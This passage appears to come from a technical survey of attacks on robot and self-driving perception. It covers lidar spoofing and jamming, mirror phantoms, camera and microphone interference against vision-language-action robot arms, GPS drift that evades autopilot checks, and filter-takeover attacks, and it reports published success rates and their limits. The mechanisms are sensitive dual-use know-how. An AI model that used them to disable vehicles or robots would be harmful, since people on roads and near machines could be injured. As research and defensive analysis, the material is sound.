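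The experimenters tested 20 objects, using grasps that had lifted the original objects in simulation. They counted a grasp as failed if the object slipped more than 2 cm or turned more than 10 degrees, so some failures are grasps in which the object swung but stayed in the gripper. The table gives averages over all the objects.

| Measure | Two fingers, original | Two fingers, AdvGrasp | Three fingers, original | Three fingers, AdvGrasp |
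|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least force that lifts 1 kg | 19.8 N | 26.1 N | 11.8 N | 19.9 N |
| Greatest mass lifted at 50 N per finger | 3.6 kg | 3.1 kg | 5.8 kg | 3.1 kg |
| Greatest push withstood | 32.8 N | 21.6 N | 43.0 N | 27.4 N |

The attack made grasps weaker on average but was unreliable for individual objects. When gripped with two fingers, 6 of the 20 altered objects needed less force to lift than the originals. At a mass of 1 kg, the altered toy airplane needed half as much force as the original, but the greatest mass the gripper could lift also fell by half, so an object can become easier to hold by one measure and harder by the other.

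In the physical test, the experimenters printed a soup can and a lotion container, each in its original and altered shape, and filled them with lead balls to bring them to 1 kg. A two-finger gripper squeezed the can with 20 newtons and the lotion container with 30. It lifted both originals and dropped both altered versions. In simulation, the average minimum grip force was 16.2 newtons for the original can and 32.0 for the altered one, and 27.9 and 32.8 for the lotion containers. A slightly stronger squeeze might therefore have held the altered lotion container. The paper describes one grasp per object and doesn't give the number of trials.

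### Whether a shape attack is an attack on observations

This section includes shape attacks partly because a robot senses an object's shape. For a planner that uses only depth, shape is the part of an object's appearance that matters, and a misleading shape can draw the gripper to a bad spot. In the AdvGrasp experiments, PointNetGPD, a network that rates grasps from the local shape, misjudged grasps that failed in the physics simulation.

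Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, come closer to attacking a policy. They deform an object, run the policy on it in simulation, and use the policy's success rate to guide the next deformation, which requires no gradients. A real arm's success at inserting a plug fell from 90% to 22.5% over 40 trials when it was given a printed version of one altered plug. For a planner that chooses grasps from a point cloud, success fell from 80% to 30% on a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% on a screwdriver, with 20 trials for each altered object.

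Further training on the altered shape raised the success rate on the real arm to 90%, so the plug could still be inserted. The lower success rate before that training doesn't show that the policy was deceived, though. The policy acts on state readings that don't include the plug's shape, so its learned movements didn't suit the new plug.

The case against including AdvGrasp is stronger. It optimizes an object against a fixed grasp, with no camera or policy involved, so by the test in the first section it is an attack on mechanics. A robot that saw the altered shape correctly might choose a better grasp, but the experiments didn't let it choose again. The 2019 shapes are also mainly a mechanical attack, since they make the object itself harder to grasp.

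The cause of the point-cloud planner's failures is unclear. The planner may have chosen a bad grasp on an object that was still easy to hold, or the deformation may have removed the good grasps. A simulator could separate the two by giving the planner the altered object's point cloud while the gripper closes on the original. Failures in that test would come from the planner's input, while failures that appeared only when the gripper closed on the altered object would come from that object's mechanics.

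## False signals in lidar and cameras

Painted lines, patches and reshaped objects change the scene and leave the sensors working correctly. An attack on the measurement instead alters *g* in *o* = *g*(*s*), so that a sensor reports something false about a scene that may be unchanged. A lidar that registers a false laser pulse as an echo reports a surface where there is only air, so even a flawless policy would act on wrong information. Only another source of information, such as a second sensor, could expose the error.

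### How lidar measures distance

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse and times its echo. If Δ*t* is the time between the two and *c* is the speed of light, the distance is

*d* = *c* · Δ*t* / 2

because the light travels there and back. The echo from a car 30 meters away returns after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and each nanosecond of error changes the distance by 15 centimeters. The lidar repeats the measurement in many directions. The resulting points form a point cloud, in which a detector looks for clusters shaped like cars or people.

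A basic lidar can't distinguish its own echo from other light of the same wavelength that arrives during the measurement. A pulse that arrives at the wrong moment therefore produces a point at the wrong distance, and enough such points close together make a phantom object. To hide a real object, an attacker can move its points elsewhere in the point cloud or flood the receiver with pulses until it loses the true echoes. False points can also mislead software that estimates a car's position from the point cloud, as Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) showed in *SLAMSpoof*.

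*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how hiding an object can lead to a collision. The lidar must outweigh the car's other sensors when the software combines them, and the attack must continue with few gaps as the car gets close. A phantom, by contrast, may need to last only a few frames to make a car brake hard.

### Phantom objects from 2015 to 2020

The first lidar attack, by Petit and colleagues in 2015, sent the lidar's own pulses back to it from another place. The false points always appeared farther away than the attacker's equipment, so they never formed the nearest obstacle. Later attackers predicted when the lidar would fire, which let them place points closer to the car.

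Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, were the first to aim false points at the network that interprets the point cloud. Placing points without regard to the network did not fool it, so they optimized the pattern with full access to the model. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, did not need that access because they imitated the visible surface of a vehicle. A car that is far away or half hidden returns few points, and detectors learn to accept such sparse clusters as cars. The 2019 attack succeeded with about 60 false points and the 2020 attack with about 200, according to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023).

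Both groups tested their attacks on the Velodyne VLP-16, an early lidar that scans in a fixed pattern. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues later measured nine lidars and found that the VLP-16 was the only one on which an attacker could place points in a pattern chosen beforehand. On that lidar they placed more than 6,000 points, enough to create a phantom object without exploiting any weakness in the detector. The 2019 and 2020 results mostly do not apply to cars with newer sensors.

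### What randomized timing and coded pulses changed

Many newer lidars fire at slightly random times. If a lidar delays each pulse by a random amount of up to 100 nanoseconds, an attacker who can't predict the delay can still send a false pulse, but its point may land anywhere along a 15-meter stretch. Points meant to form the back of a truck would then scatter along the road.

Random timing does much less to stop an attacker from hiding objects, because flooding the receiver doesn't require knowing when the lidar fires. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues erased more than 5,000 points in a 10-by-10-meter area this way, enough to hide five cars.

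Coded pulses protect lidars better. As far as outsiders can tell, the lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them and rejects returns whose gap doesn't match. An attacker who floods the lidar with pulses will sometimes match the gap by chance. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, found that ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points from two lidars with coded pulses. When they also used knowledge of the lidar's scan, they removed 100% from one and 96% from the other across 20 degrees. Across 60 degrees, the rates fell to 90% and 38%. A third lidar had such a simple code that ordinary flooding defeated it.

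A more elaborate code needs more laser light for each measurement, which could harm people's eyes, and the extra light used for the code can shorten the lidar's range. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighboring lidars from interfering with each other, not to stop attackers.

According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), none of these features is enough to keep a car from missing a pedestrian. It proposes using a neural network to reconstruct the lost points. The chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) works at an earlier stage, choosing random parameters for each pulse so that the lidar can pick out its own echoes.

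### Tests on moving vehicles

Earlier physical tests had used lidars that stood still or moved at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar at up to 60 km/h toward a pedestrian standing two meters from the lane, and attacked the lidar from the roadside, starting about 110 meters away. They used ordinary flooding against one newer lidar and the adapted attack against another, which has coded pulses. The table gives attack success at 60 km/h and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

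| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox Horizon: found without attack | Livox Horizon: attack success | Hesai AT128 (coded pulses): found without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
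| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

The result was clearer for the first lidar, where the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 20 meters away. A car at 60 km/h needs that distance to brake, not counting reaction time. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack.

The results for the lidar with coded pulses are harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 meters, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. If the attack counts as successful whenever the pedestrian goes undetected, a 50% success rate at that range is no better than no attack. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the drop in success at short range to scans in which their equipment failed to register the lidar's laser.

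The high-speed tests that hid a pedestrian used newer lidars, but no driving software was running. The same team also tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a small experimental vehicle with an older lidar that had a fixed scan pattern. The vehicle normally stopped 7 meters before an inflatable mock car. When the attack hid the mock car, the vehicle drove into it at 5 km/h or less. In a second test at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a phantom wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The team reports these outcomes but not how often they occurred over repeated runs.

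Interference can also enter a lidar through its electronics instead of its optics. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), electromagnetic interference hid a chosen object from the lidar of a car moving at less than 10 km/h. The attack worked in more than 80% of cases but only from within 4 meters, so the attacker would have to follow the car closely or wait right beside its path.

### Mirrors that add or remove objects

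A mirror needs no electronics, and the light it returns is the lidar's own, so random timing and coded pulses offer no protection against it. When a pulse hits a mirror, bounces onto an object and comes back the same way, the lidar measures

*d* = *a* + *b*

where *a* is the distance from the lidar to the mirror and *b* the distance from the mirror to the object. The lidar assumes that the light traveled in a straight line. With a mirror 6 meters away and a wall 4 meters from the mirror, it reports a surface 10 meters away, behind the mirror, where nothing stands. A mirror can also direct pulses away so that an object behind it returns no echo.

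In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects outdoors. For removal, they stood a mirror between a parked car and a traffic cone 4 meters ahead. The cone's lidar points disappeared at all four mirror angles they tried, and Autoware's map marked the spot as free space even though the cone and mirror were there. They didn't let the car drive itself toward the hidden cone, so the test shows success only at the component level.

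Yahia and colleagues had Autoware drive a car at 8 km/h toward a turn with mirrors beside it. In every successful attack, the phantom made the car stop. As they enlarged the mirrors, the detector's label for the phantom changed from "unknown" to "car", first with 65% confidence and then with 74%. The tilt of the mirrors determined when the phantom appeared. At one angle, it appeared only once the car was a few meters away, which caused an abrupt stop. At another, it appeared before the car had entered the turn.

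The team then fitted formulas to their recordings to predict where a phantom appears, how many points it has and how likely it is to appear. They used the formulas to add phantoms to a simulated car's lidar in CARLA. In all three mirror arrangements they list, the car made an emergency stop and another car hit it from behind. The rear car reacted late and had only simple rules for keeping its distance, so the collisions depend on that car as much as on the mirror.

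### Light, sound and interference at the camera

The simplest optical attack on a camera uses a projector. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) projected an optimized pattern onto stop signs, which made recognition networks fail in up to 99% of cases when the surroundings were not bright. The method is closer to a printed patch than to spoofing because the camera records the lit sign correctly, but the attacker can turn the projection off to avoid being noticed.

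Other attacks disturb the camera itself. Many cameras use a motion sensor to help steady the image. Ultrasound can make this sensor vibrate, so the camera corrects for movement that isn't happening and blurs the picture. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the image data on its way from the light-sensitive chip to the processor, which leaves colored strips or joins parts of different frames. A laser aimed at the lens can saturate the chip. A flickering laser leaves colored stripes, because the chip reads out its rows one after another.

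### Driving with disturbed cameras

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measured how such disturbances affect complete drives. It attacked Transfuser and Interfuser, two end-to-end driving agents trained by imitation, in the CARLA simulator. The attacks altered only the camera images, not the data from lidar or other sensors. The attacker could not query the agents or see their parameters. One attack imitated blur caused by sound, and another imitated strips caused by electromagnetic interference. The third, SNAL, adds faint pixel changes that make object detectors report objects that aren't there. It is purely digital, so it doesn't count as a physical attack.

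A drive's score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for every infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. An agent that finishes the route but hits two cars scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. Both agents drove the same 1.1-kilometer route in dense traffic while the attack altered every image, every 4th image or every 11th image. The agents received 20 images per second, so the sparsest attack altered about two per second.

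| Attack | Transfuser, every image | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every image | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, fainter | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, stronger | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Strips, low severity | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Strips, medium severity | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
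| Strips, high severity | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. Blurring every image cut both scores to nearly zero, and the damage lessened steadily as the attack became less frequent.

The other attacks show no such order. With severe strips on every image, Transfuser got stuck after about 3 meters, but it drove perfectly when the strips appeared on every 4th image. Sahu and colleagues suggest the effect depends on whether the strips happen to cover something important.

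Chance in the traffic may explain as much. Most of the infraction penalties are exact products of the factors above, which suggests that each score comes from a single run. Interfuser's normal run ended at 74% of the route because the agent made needless stops and ran out of time. It finished the route in 16 of its 18 attacked runs, and in three it made no infraction and scored 100. Strips on the camera are unlikely to improve driving, so differences between single entries for strips and ghost objects mean little. The collapse under continuous blur is too large and too similar in both agents to dismiss as chance, although it comes from one route and simulated blur.

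Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. An attack should make the views disagree with each other or change too abruptly. The detector classifies each set of images as normal, blur, ghost objects or strips. After training on one route, it classified all 4,450 examples from another route correctly. An earlier detector, CyberDet, reached 98.1% with about 20 times as many parameters, and three simpler methods reached 40% to 59%.

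The detector's perfect score is less impressive because it had trained on the same three simulated attacks used to test it. Two of the simpler methods, which learned only from normal images, recognized blur but not ghost objects. No attacker in the study knew about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that evading it with sound or electromagnetic waves would be hard, since the signals would have to be very precise. They leave the question of what the car should do after an alarm for future work, so the study does not measure how many crashes the detector would prevent.

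### Stripes that corrupt stereo depth

Some robots and cars measure distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and calculates

*Z* = *f* · *B* / *δ*

where *Z* is the distance, *f* the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *δ* how far the point shifts from one image to the other. Suppose *f* is 1,000 pixels and *B* is 12 centimeters. A point 12 meters away then shifts by 10 pixels. If it lies on a stripe in a pattern that repeats every 5 pixels, the neighboring stripes match equally well at shifts of 5 and 15 pixels, which correspond to distances of 24 and 8 meters. The software may choose any of the three.

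A team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can be enough, and ordinary fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

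Each camera records the stripes correctly here, but the software produces a false measurement when it combines the images. The team's remedies therefore change how the software combines them. One makes conventional algorithms recognize repeated patterns and avoid the wrong match, and another modifies the AI models. The university's account includes no error sizes or success rates, so it is unclear how often the attack or the remedies work.

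### Sensor attacks on robot arms

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on cameras and two on microphones against VLAs. The attacker knows nothing about the model and only wants the task to fail. The attacks mostly destroy information instead of steering the policy, much like the random noise in the VLA-Fool tests.

Testing every combination of attack, model and task on a real arm would take too long, so the team worked in three stages:

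1. They disturbed real sensors with lasers, projected light and inaudible sound and recorded the results. For the other camera attacks, they simulated effects that earlier researchers had documented.
2. They added these disturbances at three strengths to the images in LIBERO and ran four VLAs on all four task suites.
3. They attacked a real Franka arm with strengths chosen in simulation. The arm had two cameras and a microphone, and its task was to pick up and place a block.

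The table compares the last two stages for two of the models. The simulated figures are success rates at the strongest setting, averaged over the four suites. The microphone attacks had only one setting. On the real arm, each figure is the number of successes in 10 trials.

| Attack | π0, simulated | π0, real arm | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 | 97% | 8 |
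| Laser blinding | 53% | 0 | 48% | 0 |
| Projected light | 91% | 1 | 93% | 1 |
| Laser color strips | 76% | 3 | 83% | 0 |
| Electromagnetic color strips | 93% | 6 | 96% | 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 76% | 0 | 66% | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 61% | 1 | 45% | 0 |
| Drowning out the spoken command | 18% | 0 | 62% | 7 |
| Adding a false spoken command | 78% | 9 | 2% | 0 |

Lu and colleagues see strong agreement between simulation and reality. The microphone results support this, but most of the camera results do not. Projected light barely affected either model in simulation, but on the real arm each model succeeded only once in 10 trials under it. Ten trials are too few to establish an exact rate, but a policy with a true success rate of 91% would almost never fail nine of them.

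The simulated disturbances may have been too mild. The real task also differed from the simulated ones, and the team trained the models for it on only an hour of demonstrations, which may have left them fragile. Adding the simulated disturbances to the real arm's camera images would distinguish between the two explanations.

The effect of losing the spoken command depends on the task. In LIBERO-Goal, the same scene can go with several instructions, and all four models succeeded in at most about 10% of runs without an instruction. In the other suites, the scene largely reveals the task, and OpenVLA-OFT still completed 61% to 98% of runs. A false command ending in an order not to move stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost every time. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a component that makes the model follow instructions more closely.

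On the real arm, the attacks made the gripper drop objects, collide with things, pick up the wrong item or move erratically. The study doesn't report how often each happened.

As a defense, the team trained the models further on data, 30% of which contained simulated camera attacks of random type and strength. OpenVLA's average success rose from almost zero to 44% under medium blur and from 4% to 16% under truncation. Under projected light it hardly changed, from 42% to 45%. Success without an attack fell by about 3%. The tests used the same kinds of simulated attack as the training, at medium strength only. π0 already performed well under most of those in simulation before the extra training. The original π0 had failed on the real arm, but the team did not test the retrained version there.

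## False position, motion and joint readings

Many controllers also receive a short list of numbers that describe the machine's state, such as its position, velocity, tilt and joint angles. A drone's navigation policy often combines a depth image with the distance and direction to the goal, which software calculates from the GPS position. A self-driving car's planner needs the car's position on a map. One walking policy discussed below takes 48 numbers and no images. Twelve describe the commanded movement, the direction of gravity and the body's velocity, and 36 describe the positions, velocities and last targets of the robot's 12 joints.

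### Why a steady offset looks plausible

Suppose that a GPS receiver reports *p*ₖ + *b* at step *k*, where *p*ₖ is the true position and *b* is a constant offset. The reported movement between two readings is

(*p*ₖ₊₁ + *b*) − (*p*ₖ + *b*) = *p*ₖ₊₁ − *p*ₖ

A constant offset added to every position reading cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next, so the reported speed and direction of travel are exactly right. Each reading is also a place where the machine could be. A comparison with motion sensors can reveal the jump when the offset begins, but not if the offset grows slowly enough. According to *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025), conventional detectors that monitor a drone policy's observations miss such slow drifts.

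Random errors are easier to notice than a steady offset and do less harm. If each reading is off by about 5 meters in a random direction, the reported position jumps around in ways the machine could not have moved. Averaging 100 such readings reduces the error to about 0.5 meters, but averaging does not reduce a steady 5-meter offset.

Feedback doesn't correct a steady offset either. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the policy removed a fifth of the car's distance from the lane center at each step. If the policy receives *x* + *b* instead of the true distance *x*, the rule becomes

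*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − 0.2 (*x*ₖ + *b*)

and the car settles at *x* = −*b*. The correction that brought the car back after it passed a patch now holds it in the wrong place.

### A worked example with a drone

Suppose a drone flies toward a goal 100 meters away and stops when its GPS position matches the goal. An attacker shifts every reading 5 meters to the left. With nothing in the way, the drone heads about 3 degrees too far to the right, flies in a straight line and stops 5 meters to the right of the goal, where its reading matches the goal's position.

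Now a building stands halfway along the route, with its left edge 4 meters left of the direct line. The policy keeps a 3-meter margin as it goes around that edge, so it needs to pass 7 meters left of the line. The outcome depends on how the policy locates the building.

| Source of the building's position | Reported position when passing | True position when passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 7 m left | 2 m left | The drone hits the building |
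| Depth camera | 12 m left | 7 m left | The drone clears the building and stops 5 m right of the goal |

The depth camera prevents the collision only if the policy gives clearance priority over progress. As the drone passes the building, the goal is 8 degrees to the right but appears to be at 13.5 degrees, so steering by the false reading takes the drone closer to the wall. An offset in the opposite direction would have widened the margin around the mapped building to 8 meters. An attacker who wants a collision therefore has to know where the obstacle is.

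### GPS spoofing of learned drone policies

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) attacked a drone policy in the flight simulator AirSim. The policy was trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a policy together with estimates of how good its actions are. Every tenth of a second, the policy received a depth image and the distance and direction to the goal, then chose a speed and a turn.

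In the first test, the attacker knew the policy, could estimate the drone's depth image and could report any false position. The attack searched for a position that made the policy fly toward an obstacle, and the drone crashed. In the second test, the attacker knew only the drone's true position and had to get past the checks in PX4, a widely used autopilot. PX4 compares each GPS reading with its own prediction and ignores readings that differ too much. Jung and colleagues found in a separate simulation that PX4 accepted a gradual drift of about 1 meter per second, and they applied that limit to the flights in AirSim.

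The obstacle in the second test stood 100 meters from the start. The goal was 50 meters beyond it, either directly behind it or 30 meters to the side. The drift was meant to draw the drone toward the obstacle, and the drone hit it in both layouts. The paper plots one attacked flight and one normal flight for each layout and gives no collision or success rates. It shows that such collisions are possible, but not how often the attack would work from other starting points. The learned policy and the autopilot never ran together, so the tests don't show how the autopilot would respond to the drone's altered flight.

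Jung and colleagues blame the design of the policy. The right response to a nearby obstacle depends on whether the goal lies in front of it or behind it, so the goal's distance and direction have to affect how the network avoids obstacles. Jung and colleagues also think these numbers have a large influence because they enter the network after it has processed the image. They didn't compare this design with another, so their explanation is untested.

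Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, do report success rates for simulated drones that fly among other aircraft. Their policies receive the positions of the goal and the other aircraft relative to the drone, along with the other aircraft's velocities. A false GPS position therefore shifts the goal and the other aircraft together, as with the mapped building above, but leaves the velocities correct. They gave each policy a false offset that stayed constant throughout the flight, and ran 100 test flights.

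The best of the existing policies designed to be robust reached the goal in only about 20% to 24% of flights, and several others almost never did. A reinforcement-learned policy with no robustness training did better than several of the policies designed to be robust. Training against one kind of disturbance evidently gave little protection against another, although a policy trained on gradually stronger disturbances reached the goal almost every time.

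A failure here means that the drone ran out of time, not that it hit something. A formula pulls the drone toward the goal and pushes it around obstacles, and the policy steers only by adjusting the strength of each effect and the heading. If the simulator applies that formula to the drone's true position, the pull toward the goal stays correct during the attack, but it would not for a real drone relying on GPS.

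A second attack shifted the reported position away from the nearest aircraft, so the drone appeared to have more room than it did. The policies could still reach the goal, but many took longer routes.

### How combining sensors limits spoofing

Most self-driving systems combine GPS with lidar and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The lidar supplies a position by matching its scan to a detailed map. The usual way to combine these sources is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the inertial data and then corrects the prediction with each GPS or lidar position. For a single coordinate, the correction is

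*x*new = *x* + *K* (*z* − *x*),  with *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *x* is the predicted position, *z* the measured one, *P* the uncertainty of the prediction and *R* the uncertainty of the measurement, both expressed as variances. The filter usually also ignores or limits a measurement if (*z* − *x*)² / (*P* + *R*) exceeds a threshold, commonly 3.841.

A false GPS position can therefore move the estimate only a little when the filter's uncertainty is low. Higher uncertainty loosens the check and gives more weight to positions that pass it. Suppose *R* is 1 square meter and *P* is one ninth of that. The largest false jump that passes the check is 2.1 meters, and it moves the estimate by a tenth of that, or 0.2 meters. If *P* rises to 1 square meter, a jump of 2.8 meters passes and moves the estimate by half of that, or 1.4 meters.

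Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, measured how well this protection works in the filter used by Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. They searched for the false GPS positions that would cause the largest error over ten seconds. With artificial, noise-free sensor data, the error never exceeded 0.076 meters, because five lidar corrections arrived between GPS readings. With data from a real drive, the error stayed below 0.895 meters, the distance at which a car leaves a local road, in 76% of the ten-second periods. But in 14%, it passed 2 meters and grew exponentially.

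In those periods, the false GPS readings moved the estimate so far that the filter began to reject the correct lidar positions as outliers, which Shen and colleagues call a take-over. Take-overs were associated with high uncertainty in the filter at the start of the attack and in the lidar positions during it. Both come from ordinary sensor noise and matching errors, so the attacker can't create these moments but can wait for one. FusionRipper, the attack Shen and colleagues designed, holds a steady offset in the GPS readings until the car drifts noticeably within its lane, which suggests that the filter is uncertain, and then makes the offset grow.

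The table gives success rates on the Apollo recording for attacks that could last up to two minutes. A wrong-way attack has to move the car into the oncoming lane.

| False GPS positions | Off the road | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Steady offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset, without waiting for uncertainty | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| FusionRipper | 98.0% | 97.0% |

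The drone in the worked example could not correct a steady offset, but such an offset usually fails here because the lidar supplies an independent position. With two less accurate filters designed for general robotics, though, random offsets alone pushed the estimate off the road in more than 95% of cases.

Over six recordings, FusionRipper succeeded in at least 97% of off-road attacks and 91.3% of wrong-way attacks, using the best settings for each recording, chosen after trying them all. With settings chosen beforehand by a more realistic method, average success was 84.2% and 80.7%, respectively. The experiments fed false positions to the filter in software, and the main results assume that a false shift in the estimate moves the car equally far in the opposite direction. Shen and colleagues report that success changed by less than 4% when they included the car's steering corrections. An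 attacker would have to follow the car and track its position accurately.

### Lidar localization without other sensors

The lidar that limits GPS spoofing can itself supply a false position. *SLAMSpoof*, the work of Nagata and colleagues mentioned earlier, uses lidar spoofing against software that works out a vehicle's position by matching each scan to earlier scans or a map. Some surroundings determine the position poorly. Beside one long flat wall, for example, a scan fixes the distance to the wall but not the position along it. The attack looks for the points that supply the missing information. The importance of point *i* is

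*I*ᵢ = | **w** · **s**ᵢ |

where **w** is the direction in which the whole scan determines the vehicle's position and rotation least well, and **s**ᵢ is the direction that point *i* determines best. A place is vulnerable if its important points lie close together, as in open areas with few landmarks, because one attacker can then disturb most of them. Among buildings, the undisturbed points on other sides usually keep the estimate correct.

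In simulation, this analysis mattered more than the attack itself. Adding false points produced an average error of 11.0 meters from the chosen location and 0.7 meters from random ones, and removing points produced 14.1 and 1.1 meters. Nagata and colleagues then tested three localization programs on a real ground vehicle:

| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing points | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
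| Adding a false wall | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's headline figure of more than 4.2 meters for all three programs, which is wider than a typical lane, applies only to removal. In simulation, false walls had generally done more damage than removal. Nagata and colleagues attribute the reversal to their equipment, which could add points to only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

The vehicle in this test relied on lidar alone, and the experimenters limited its range to 50 meters to make some parts of the route more vulnerable than others. The errors measured were in the estimated path, so the test doesn't show how a car that also used GPS and inertial sensors would have driven. Such a car could reject the false lidar positions, but a disturbed lidar might also create the uncertainty that FusionRipper exploits. Neither study tests the two attacks together.

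### Orientation errors in a walking robot

Sound can also disturb the gyroscopes and accelerometers in small machines by shaking their tiny moving parts, as in the ultrasound attacks on cameras described earlier. Jung and colleagues note that earlier researchers had disturbed sensors with ultrasound and magnetic fields. A legged robot estimates its tilt from its gyroscopes and accelerometers, so an error in their readings can affect its balance at every step.

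Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, studied how much error it takes to make a four-legged ANYmal robot fall. Their main target was a reinforcement-learned walking policy that had served in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments. It rarely failed in the field. They trained a second policy, the adversary, to make it fall by changing three things:

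- The robot's estimated orientation, by up to 3 degrees about each axis.
- The commands telling it where to walk, by up to 0.5 meters per second in each direction and 0.5 radians per second in turning.
- The forces on its feet, by up to 15 newtons.

The adversary lost reward for every moment the robot stayed up and gained reward for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its joints. Training the adversary only to reduce the walking policy's reward didn't work, because it learned to make the robot walk badly instead of fall. Shi and colleagues also penalized abrupt changes in the adversary's output, since real estimation errors don't flip between extremes at every step.

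Within these limits, none of the three changes made the robot fall by itself, but any two together did, as did all three. Only the orientation errors are an attack on observations. False commands change the robot's instructions, and changes of force are pushes on the body, which the first section excluded from attacks on observations. The robot also fell without orientation errors when false commands and changes of force were combined.

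The adversary's strength comes largely from timing. Shi and colleagues compared a learned adversary with four standard tests that push the robot's body at random, using the same maximum force and a simpler policy without images. The standard tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, whereas the adversary made the robot fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot by pushing it and changing its commands, and three succeeded.

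On the physical robot, Shi and colleagues used only orientation errors and commands, because they couldn't reproduce the simulated forces accurately. The robot stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees, and the experimenters stopped the test before it hit the ground. Both results matched the simulation. The robot's orientation estimate was off by almost 3 degrees at worst during an ordinary walk on a flat indoor floor, so errors of that size occur naturally, although not in the sequence that the adversary chose.

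Shi and colleagues then trained the walking policy further, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of the usual random disturbances. With orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, new adversaries could not make the retrained policy fall in simulation or on the physical robot, where the operator also added pushes. The robot followed its commands about as accurately as before, with an average change of at most 0.008 meters per second across four types of terrain. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a new attack does not prove that none exists.

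The study tests robustness more than it demonstrates a physical attack. The adversary chose each error from the robot's current readings and added it to the estimate, whereas an attacker using sound would have to produce the right errors from outside at the right moments. The study also did not alter the joint readings, because modern joint sensors have negligible errors. That is a good reason in a study of natural errors, but it doesn't show how the policy would respond to falsified joint readings. The same method also made a conventional controller fail on a simulated Unitree A1 robot through its commands and orientation estimate, so the weakness isn't specific to learned policies.

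## Whether attacks on driving work in real vehicles

Most of the attacks on driving described so far ran in simulation, on recorded video or against a single network. For one of them to endanger a car on a public road, four premises have to hold:

1. The pattern still fools the model after printing, when a camera sees it from a moving car.
2. A pattern made on a surrogate model also fools the model inside the vehicle.
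3. The fooled model changes what the whole vehicle does.
4. The attacker can place the pattern where the car sees it for long enough.

All four must hold for the same attack, but most studies test one or two and assume the rest, partly because of cost. In a review of driving attacks, Shen and colleagues put the price of a self-driving test vehicle at about $250,000.

### Printed signs seen from the road

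Researchers have long disagreed about whether printed patterns still work when the viewpoint moves. According to the title of a 2017 paper, there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples for object detectors in autonomous vehicles. Researchers countered this in two 2018 papers with physical demonstrations.

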